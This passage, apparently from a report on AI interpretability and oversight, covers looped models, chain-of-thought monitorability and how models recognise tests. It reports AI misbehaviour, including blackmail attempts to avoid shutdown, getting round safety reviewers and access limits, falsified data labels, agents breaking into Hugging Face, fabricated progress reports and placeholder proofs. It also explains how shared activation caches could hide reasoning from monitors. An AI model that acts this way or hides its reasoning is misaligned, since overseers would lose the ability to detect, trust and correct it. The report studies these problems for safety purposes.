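
Looped models may be easier to read than their depth suggests. The number of loops varied unpredictably during Huginn's training, so its final layers had to learn to turn the state into a token after almost any number of loops. Ouro's training scored its prediction after every loop. Researchers can therefore stop either model early and read its prediction at that point.

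*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded Huginn's most probable answer to multiple-choice questions at each of 30 loops. The model typically spread its probability over several options, then concentrated it on one, and either kept that answer or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, usually away from the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and switching improved its accuracy. Replacing the wrong answers with unrelated ones shortened the period of uncertainty by 54%.

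*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate results in Huginn's states during arithmetic and, less encouragingly, found no clear stage at which these came before the final answer. The two findings can both be right, because a change in the model's leading answer shows that it is still processing the question, but not what caused the change.

Geiping and colleagues also saw unfamiliar patterns in Huginn. For many tokens, the model's state settled at one point, but for some it moved in circles, as it did for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. They compare this to the circles that small transformers use for modular addition. Researchers have worked out what those circles do, but nobody knows yet whether Huginn's do anything similar.

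Ouro's readouts are often not very informative. In one informal test on the larger model, the output was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens, and many of the remaining changes only affected the phrasing. A monitor could still use the readouts to find the few tokens for which the extra loops mattered, but it would get only one word per loop, whereas a written chain of thought gives whole sentences.

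### Sharing stored activations between loops

One money-saving technique could remove the limit on depth. When a transformer processes a token, it stores some of the activations in a KV cache so that later tokens can attend to them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a looped model needs more memory with each loop because every loop produces new activations.

Geiping and colleagues save memory by reusing a fixed number of slots. With 16 slots, the seventeenth loop overwrites what the first one stored. Huginn's performance on a chat test didn't fall even with four slots.

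This creates a new path through the model. Suppose there are ten loops and five slots, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first stored. When the next token starts its own first loop, it reads what the previous token stored in its sixth. A late result then reaches an early stage without passing through a written word, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. Each token can add about five loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the hidden path could be roughly 5,000 loops long instead of ten, even if the written tokens were only filler.

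A model that has this path doesn't necessarily use it. Huginn wasn't trained with shared slots, and nobody has shown that it passes long calculations along this way. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops twice, got worse when its developers tried sharing one cache between the loops, so they kept two. Without sharing, each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, so the limit on depth holds.

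### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI published its report on testing GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra but would make less of the model's thinking visible. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer.

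Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

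OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused and said that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He was one of Korbak's co-authors on a 2025 paper that advised developers to consider how new architectures would affect that monitoring.

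As Hashim notes, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that it does. But the statement about depth doesn't depend on looping. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once. A shallow looped model can therefore do less hidden reasoning than a deep ordinary one.

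If the figure covers every route through the model, it is fairly reassuring. A factor of two is less than the difference between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, and people don't treat the largest as a new kind of AI. Astra would still have to write out its reasoning to solve long problems. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later OpenAI models may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Even a doubling would equal years of growth in the depth of ordinary transformers.

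Greenblatt's remaining concerns were mostly about future developments. OpenAI might have trained Astra with more loops than it currently uses, which would let the company increase the number later with little effort. Huginn's success with 64 loops makes this plausible, though some looped models do not perform well with more loops than they were trained on. Other companies might also copy the technique and extend it. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about this precedent than about Astra itself.

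Pachocki's statement also left unclear how OpenAI counts depth. The figure rules out a longer path through shared activations only if it refers to the longest path through a whole answer, rather than to one token at a time. OpenAI has not said whether Astra shares activations between loops.

One informal test suggests that Astra can do more silent reasoning than people would expect from a factor of two. Models had to track the values of a few variables through a long list of simple operations and give only the final value. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model. Some of this advantage came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still handled about three times as many steps in versions designed to block the obvious ones. Better training could produce the same advantage without any unusual architecture, so the test doesn't show how Astra works.

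OpenAI found in tests that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, but Pachocki has attributed the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture. Kahn reported that OpenAI would share more about Astra's design. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues were still relying on press reports and Pachocki's single comparison with GPT-4.

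## Is there a limit in principle to what people can understand about a model?

OpenAI could settle most of the questions about Astra's architecture by publishing it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people would still not understand such a model, even with all its weights and unlimited time. An argument for this view has to show more than that the work is hard or unfinished. It also shouldn't imply that people can't understand things they clearly do understand, such as a thermometer or the solar system.

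### Epistemic opacity

The best-known argument in philosophy began with computer simulations, such as those of the climate. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know all of its relevant steps. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Applied to a language model, the idea gives this argument:

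1. To understand how a process reached its result, a person must know all of its relevant steps.
2. A language model's answer involves more steps than any person could examine.
3. So nobody can understand how the model reached its answer.

Nobody could examine every step of a large model's computation. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need about 500 years to check the operations for a single token.

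The claim that understanding requires knowing every step is much weaker. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys doesn't specify which steps are relevant. If a step is large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given time, scientists can know the steps. If a step is as small as one addition, it is doubtful that every step is relevant. Either way, the simulation would not be opaque in Humphreys's sense.

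Knowing every step of a computation isn't enough to understand it, just as a full list of a model's multiplications doesn't explain its answer. Beisbart imagines "super-scientist Susan", who has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may know that a variable rose above 1, and what value every other variable had just before, without grasping which of them made it rise.

People can also understand a result without following every step. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it by using a computer to check more than 1,000 cases, too many to check by hand in a reasonable time, but they understand why checking those cases is enough.

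Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, based on how difficult it is for people to know and understand why a result came out as it did. One climate model predicted that sea levels would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. An explanation of this result through the computer's electronics or calculations would be too long for anyone to know. An explanation through the simulated climate needs only the starting conditions, the equations and good evidence that the program solved them properly. Scientists can know all of these, but they would still struggle to say how the result would change if the model treated clouds differently.

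Like a climate model, a language model runs on electronics and calculations. Climate scientists can explain their model in terms of oceans and clouds because they put these into it before they ran it. Nobody wrote the equivalent concepts into a language model, so interpretability researchers have to discover them, as they did when they found the Texas features that link Dallas to Austin. Humphreys's argument therefore shows that understanding a model is difficult, but not that it is impossible.

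*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that Humphreys later said neural networks have "representational opacity", which concerns what their internal patterns stand for as well as the steps of their computation. In 2017, Humphreys and a co-author asked whether some of these patterns might be "permanently unknowable". That comes close to the idea of xeno-representations, but they raised it only as a question.

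### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues show mathematically that a model has more possible properties than people could describe. They count any set of the model's internal states as a property, whether it contains the states in which the refusal feature is active or an arbitrary selection of states.

1. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle put all descriptions in a list, starting with the shortest.
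2. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the model has infinitely many possible states.
3. No list can include every property of infinitely many states.
4. So some properties have no description.

Step 3 is a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor. If someone claims to have listed every property, we can build one that is missing from the list. We start with an endless sequence of different states. The new property includes the first state exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, the second state exactly when the second property leaves it out, and so on. It therefore differs from every property on the list.

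The proof is correct, but it also applies to a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury can take any value on a continuous scale, so a thermometer has properties that nobody can describe. People understand thermometers anyway, because those properties are arbitrary collections of heights that have nothing to do with how a thermometer works.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that their argument covers only what a model could contain. A stronger objection is that a real model is a finite file, so any property it computes has a finite description, which consists of the file itself and instructions for which result to read. The model therefore can't compute a property that has no finite description.

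Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. With *N* states there are 2ᴺ possible properties, because each state either has a given property or doesn't. For example, two neurons that can only be on or off have four states and 16 possible properties.

| States in the property | Number of such properties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never true |
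| 1 | 4 | Both neurons are on |
| 2 | 6 | The neurons match |
| 3 | 4 | At least one neuron is on |
| 4 | 1 | Always true |

All 16 properties have short descriptions, but the number of properties grows quickly as neurons are added. Five such neurons have 32 states and about 4.3 billion properties. Ten have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. Marking each of the 1,024 states as in or out is enough to describe any one of these properties, and takes 1,024 bits. Most properties have no description much shorter than that, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties. Fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list.

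People can describe every property of a finite network, but a counting argument shows that most of these descriptions would be far too long to use. The argument doesn't show whether the properties a trained model uses have short descriptions, because training favours properties that help to predict text rather than choosing them at random. A property can only help with new text if it follows some regularity. Many regularities are easy to state, though some might take hundreds of pages.

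### Representation mismatch

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that what makes a language model useful also prevents people from fully explaining it. Cheng compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists.

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
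2. They would then have a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are the ones that rules can't capture, because abilities that rules could capture wouldn't have required a large model.

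The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, but the evidence for step 4 concerns rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. Those rules were too weak, but rules extracted from a trained model could be much better. A computer that runs a language model already follows exact rules, so some set of rules reproduces everything the model does. That set is far too long to read, so the argument shows at most that a complete explanation would be too large.

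Cheng anticipates this and argues that the obstacle is structural. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force of the last cut and therefore on the previous angle. Everything depends continuously on everything else, whereas language, logic and formulas use separate pieces. Cheng compares describing such a system to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, and calls the problem representation mismatch.

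A system can be explainable even when nobody could write it as a practical list of if-then rules. Physicists describe such systems all the time. Every planet pulls on every other, and each pull changes continuously as the planets move, but Newton's few short equations cover all of it. The modular addition network works by continuous rotation, and researchers explained it with a formula too.

People can also explain things without being able to reproduce them in full. Biologists can explain why a population of bacteria became resistant to a drug without having rules that predict which bacterium will mutate next. The Dallas experiments explained one answer but not most others. Cheng accepts that such local understanding is possible and recommends that interpretability research use it to narrow "the most dangerous blind spots". The remaining claim, that nobody will write a complete and readable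 set of rules for a language model, is plausible but much less dramatic.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, people still have to find it. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons. Checking a billion sets per second would take about 40 trillion years, so researchers need a method that avoids checking most of them.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which questions about a network's circuits can be answered efficiently. They studied networks made only of ordinary neuron layers, which transformers also contain. Many of the questions are NP-hard, so no method can answer them efficiently for every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the problem classes P and NP are different.

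| What researchers want to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Efficient method exists |
| A circuit that reproduces one answer, including one neuron it can't do without | Efficient method exists |
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces one answer | NP-hard |
| A few neurons whose removal changes one answer | NP-hard |
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the answer to every input | NP-hard, and probably harder than the single-answer version |

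Using a shallow network doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest size.

The third row is much harder than the second because it limits the circuit's size. To find a circuit with one essential neuron, we can put the neurons in any order and switch them off from the start of the list. The network gives its usual answer with none switched off, and we can assume it doesn't with all of them off. At some point in between, switching off one more neuron must change the answer, and repeatedly halving the list finds that neuron in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, and there is no comparable shortcut for finding a small one.

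Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some disappointing results. A popular automated method tests a model's components one at a time and removes each one that barely affects the answer. It runs quickly, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general. The circuits it returns may contain useless parts or fail on inputs nobody tested.

A worst-case result rules out a method that is guaranteed to work efficiently on every network, including those designed to be difficult. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is difficult. Software often solves large NP-hard scheduling problems because real timetables are more orderly than the worst possible ones. Trained networks might have helpful structure too, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also show that some of the single-answer problems can be translated into a standard logic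 problem for which good solvers exist.

The theorems also concern the search for an explanation, not people's ability to understand it. A hard sudoku can take hours to solve, but anyone can follow the finished grid. An explanation doesn't have to be a circuit, either. Barez and colleagues describe work from the 1990s in which researchers grouped the internal states of a recurrent network and explained its decisions as moves between groups.

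### Several explanations for one network

Researchers may also find too many explanations. Suppose a made-up network receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has two routes to the answer. If [*x*] means *x* with negative values turned into zero, they are

route A = [*a* + *b*] − 2[*a* + *b* − 1]

route B = [*a* − *b*] + [*b* − *a*]

The network adds the two results and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

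| *a* | *b* | Route A | Route B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A researcher who ablates route B finds that route A gives every answer correctly, and may report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another researcher ablates route A and reports that the network checks for "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Each explanation passes the usual test. The researchers can resolve the difference by sharing their results, because the full explanation includes both routes.

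A second ambiguity is harder to remove. In route A, the neuron [*a* + *b*] takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It might represent the number of inputs that are on, or only whether at least one is on, in which case the difference between 1 and 2 has no meaning. Both readings predict the right answer for every input. They also predict the same answers as each other if researchers ablate route B and set the neurons in route A by hand to any of their usual values.

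Researchers who searched very small networks exhaustively have found several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence that one method finds markedly different circuits in language models when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. Some of that variation may come from an unreliable method, so it doesn't prove that all the circuits are equally good.

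A network can have several competing explanations and still be comprehensible, since a person can follow each of them. But researchers should be careful about calling any of them *the* explanation. Two explanations that agree on every test so far could still disagree on an input nobody has tried, and the choice between them would then matter.

### Yampolskiy's thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI will be both unexplainable and incomprehensible. He means that, for some of its decisions, people could not completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

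1. A fully accurate explanation includes everything that affected the decision.
2. In an advanced model, a huge number of factors affect a decision in combination.
3. People can keep track of only a few factors at once.
4. So any explanation that people can follow leaves something out.

The conclusion follows, but it matters less than it seems to, because what an explanation leaves out may not affect the outcome. Suppose a bank's model uses 1,000 factors and approves a loan at 50 points. Income and past repayments supply most of the points, and the other 998 factors together add or subtract at most 10. If an applicant has 70 points from income and repayments, those two factors fully explain the approval. If the applicant has only 55, the other factors could change the decision, and leaving them out of the explanation could be seriously misleading.

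A standard of full accuracy would rule out nearly every explanation in science. Engineers understand why a bridge stands without accounting for every atom. In the modular addition network, the simplified formula performed better than the network itself. Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying for rare but serious failures, since these could depend on the factors that a good summary omits.

Recent mathematics gives a reason to doubt the general rule, often cited by people who share this view, that a less capable mind can't understand a more capable one. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. Park describes how an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, using tools from a distant area of number theory. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put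 it into terms that other mathematicians could use. So people were able to understand a disproof that they had failed to find for 80 years.

But the model had written that argument for people to read. The mathematicians explained why the conjecture is false, but they did not explain what happened inside the model when it found the disproof.

### Abstraction and shared understanding

Abstraction answers the arguments from opacity and representation mismatch, as well as Yampolskiy's. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have only "a mountain of computer tape", with nothing on it labelled as turbulence or temperature. Physicists understand water because they have those concepts and can ignore the individual molecules. In the same way, people don't need every step of a model's calculation, a rule for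 every input or a list of every factor to understand it.

But nobody can guarantee that a model has a good summary. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Temperature has a similar limitation, since people can't use it to predict the path of a single molecule, but they rarely need to. They may care a great deal about the inputs on which a model's summary fails.

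Groups can help when an explanation is too long for one person. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the company that builds it can explain how it flies. Humphreys accepts that scientists often divide their work this way, but argues that in practice not even a group could reproduce or understand the calculations in most simulations. A thousand people could split the 16 billion operations for one token and finish in about six months, but they would then be in Susan's position. Sharing works only if the explanation divides into parts that people can connect, so it doesn't help when a concept is missing.

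Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, points out that governments have long relied on bureaucracies that no one person can follow, which they manage through specialists and audits. In the discussion below the essay, Schliesser agrees that relying on a language model resembles relying on human experts in this respect. One reader, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why an office made a decision, but no known auditor can do this for a language model. Schliesser doesn't rule out that better tools will make it possible.

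### New mathematics and help from AI

Humphreys also accepts that new mathematics could remove the opacity of some simulations by giving scientists a direct solution where they now need a computer. This weakens the claim that the opacity is essential, because opacity that new mathematics can remove is not due to human nature.

The best reply to representation mismatch is that people can invent new mathematics, as they did when they developed calculus to describe continuous change. New mathematics can also shorten a description that seemed hopelessly long, as the right Fourier transform did for networks that multiply. It can't overturn Cantor's theorem or make NP-hard problems easy, but neither limit shows that people can't understand a trained model.

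AI systems can help people get through the volume of work. They already label neurons far faster than people could, and they may find circuits that people would miss. But the hardness results apply to them too, so they aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

Cheng argues that AI can't make complete explanation possible, partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex system from fully describing itself. But the theorem shows only that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove every true statement about arithmetic. Gödel's proof depends on such a system being able to describe itself. Cheng also objects that if a larger model explains a smaller one, the larger model then needs explaining. But if people can test the explanation, for example by predicting the effect of an intervention, they don't need to understand the model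 that produced it. The nine mathematicians didn't need to understand OpenAI's model to check its argument.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) takes the optimistic view that people can fully interpret neural networks, with about as much effort as it takes to interpret biological ones. Researchers can record everything in an artificial network, change any part of it and run it again, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. This access is a good reason to expect progress, but the comparison also suggests that the work could take a long time, since neuroscientists are still far from fully explaining the human brain.

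Help from AI is also only as good as the tests people apply to it. Park describes an attempt to have an automated system translate the Erdős disproof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory the proof needed, and the system filled the gaps with placeholders that the computer accepted even though they proved nothing.

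## What do overseers lose when they cannot read or explain a model?

Companies already run advanced models that nobody understands well, though no one has shown that people can never understand them. The people who oversee these models have four jobs, and each needs a different kind of understanding.

| Job | What an overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Detect misbehaviour | Readable evidence that looks different when the model misbehaves |
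| Predict behaviour in new settings | Knowledge of what the behaviour depends on |
| Find the cause of an incident | A record of how it came about that people can check against the model's actions |
| Correct the model | A cause that developers can change, and a way to check that the change carries over to other situations |

### Detecting misbehaviour

Detection requires the least understanding. A monitor, usually a second language model, checks what the first model writes and does, and flags anything suspicious. This requires evidence, but not an understanding of how the first model works.

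OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, that measure how much evidence the chain of thought provides. In each, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about it, such as whether the model cheated. Some monitors see only the model's tool use and final answer, some see only its chain of thought, and others see everything.

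To mark the monitor's answers, researchers have to know the truth themselves. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, establish it in three ways.

- They add something to the prompt, such as a patient's own opinion about a diagnosis, and measure whether the model's answers shift. The monitor has to notice the influence.
- They set mathematics and physics problems that experts know how to solve in only a few ways. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find signs of one of those methods.
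- They set coding tasks that no honest program can complete. If the program passes its checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to spot it.

In the simplest case, the monitor's score is

share of real cases flagged × share of innocent cases left alone.

Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores zero. Unlike many common measures, this score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves. Overseers spend more of their time on false alarms when misbehaviour is rarer, but the score doesn't reflect this. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs, which gives it a score of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). If the model misbehaves in half of 1,000 runs, the monitor raises 500 alarms and 450 are right. If the model misbehaves in 1% of them, the same monitor raises 108 alarms and only 9 are right.

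In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, generally even when the chain of thought was all they saw. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Monitors did badly when they had only actions or short chains of thought. Guan and colleagues doubt that people could use future AI systems safely in those conditions without much better monitors.

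### What the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought doesn't record everything that influenced an answer. Researchers look for omissions by adding an influence to the prompt. Guan and colleagues use a design from earlier studies by Turpin, Chen and others, in which a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model then picks D more often but never mentions the professor, its reasoning text has omitted something that influenced the answer.

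Researchers usually can't tell whether a hint caused a particular answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. They can only work out the minimum share of answers that the hint caused. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without a hint pointing to D, and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor gets the full score for detecting the hint's influence if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint, and about half the score if it attributes 35%.

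How much the text leaves out varies greatly between tests. In one, models judged who was in the wrong in real anecdotes from an internet forum, and monitors were very poor at telling when a verdict had shifted to suit the user. In another, the model's tools were broken, and monitors missed some cases in which it falsely reported success. Such a lie takes little thought, so the model may not need to write anything about it. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the only misses that Guan and colleagues could find seemed to come from mislabelled examples.

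Some researchers argue that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful, as long as a monitor can tell from it whether the model is doing something harmful. That is reasonable for detection, but someone who wants to learn from the text why a model acted as it did needs it to be faithful, at least about those reasons.

### Better behaved and harder to monitor

The results from December 2025 were fairly encouraging. Reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability in two of OpenAI's largest training runs, though the company acknowledged that two runs were little evidence. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI also found it reassuring that models had little control over their reasoning text, since this makes it harder for them to hide anything.

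Both findings looked weaker after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most reasoning lengths. This is mainly because it writes shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs.

The gap mostly closed at longer lengths but remained in some tests. For example, when a patient's opinion influenced Astra's diagnosis, the reasons in its chain of thought tended to appear independent of that opinion. However, Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, and monitors given only actions did better on Astra overall.

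In the same report, Astra did much better than Sol on tests of alignment.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

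OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so they are decent evidence that its good behaviour carries over to new situations. The last row is less convincing because OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and a model whose chain of thought reveals less could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The other three tests depend on what the model did.

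The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found further changes that could make monitoring harder. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, but it had much less control over long stretches. People could usually still understand Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute did not test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitors.

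Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI pushed it to do so. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the worrying findings come largely from tests of this kind, and Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

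The caveats are fair, but Astra's monitorability also fell in ordinary tests where nobody had asked it to hide anything. If the institute's figures are roughly right, Astra can do much more than Sol without written reasoning.

### When a model recognises a test

Overseers can't observe a model in every situation it will meet, so they test it in some and extrapolate to the rest. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. If it recognises a test, it may behave well for that reason alone.

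Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy. A trustworthy model never misbehaves, while an untrustworthy one would misbehave in 5% of real situations but never in a test it recognises. The model then passes all 100 of its tests.

| Tests an untrustworthy model would recognise | Remaining chance that the model is untrustworthy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| Half | 0.8% |
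| 90% | 6.2% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, a perfect record has told the overseer nothing.

A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. The Jacobian lens, which translates some of a model's activations into words, can reveal part of this recognition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat" as the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, and also showed "fake" and "fictional".

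Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions for 28 words and fragments that indicate a test, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". With the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with 0 of 180 without the ablation. Zero attempts in 180 runs would normally suggest a true rate below about 2%, but the rate rose to 7% once the model mostly stopped treating the scenario as a test.

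The model still refused to blackmail in the large majority of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. The ablation may also have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a perfect test result can depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested.

Astra's outputs often mention that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found such mentions in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

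OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra still mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it doesn't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

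Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation. The UK institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, and it was right. The results are much less alarming if Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly suspects they are simulated.

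Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

### Finding the cause of an incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a benchmark test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR investigated. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*, the agents' chains of thought were essential for working out how they came to act together as a "swarm". Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's investigation, wrote that not having them "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

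A log of actions records what an agent did, but often not what it was trying to do or what else it considered. OpenAI later ran its models on problems like those behind the incident. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% of the chains of thought included some speculation about other agents and about contacting them. For Astra the figure was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. Without the chains of thought, OpenAI could have counted the attempts but not the runs in which a model only considered making contact. Astra's low figure is harder to interpret than Sol's, though, because Astra may also have considered contact without writing it down.

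A model's activations can help overseers when its text misleads them. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor had replaced the results with false reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model mentioned none of this and instead described progress it had made up. An overseer who read only the answer might think the model was covering up bad news about its developer.

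But while the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently mistaken the reports for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. That doesn't excuse the invented progress, but it suggests a fault other than loyalty to Anthropic. The evidence is weaker than in the blackmail audit, because in that audit Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to test their effect.

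Investigators can also have readable text but too much of it to review. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that one researcher who analysed the Hugging Face incident said agents produce more activity than people can realistically monitor without using more AI.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it looked for incidents of its own. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. An AI search had chosen which transcripts to include, and it missed a set that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

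At one minute per transcript and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and 4,000 years to read them all. A person could probably follow most of these transcripts individually, but nobody can read the whole record, so what people learn about it depends on how well the filters and the reviewing model work.

### Correcting the model

Developers can sometimes correct a model without explaining it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the grading of its answers. A developer can make such changes and measure the results without reading any activations.

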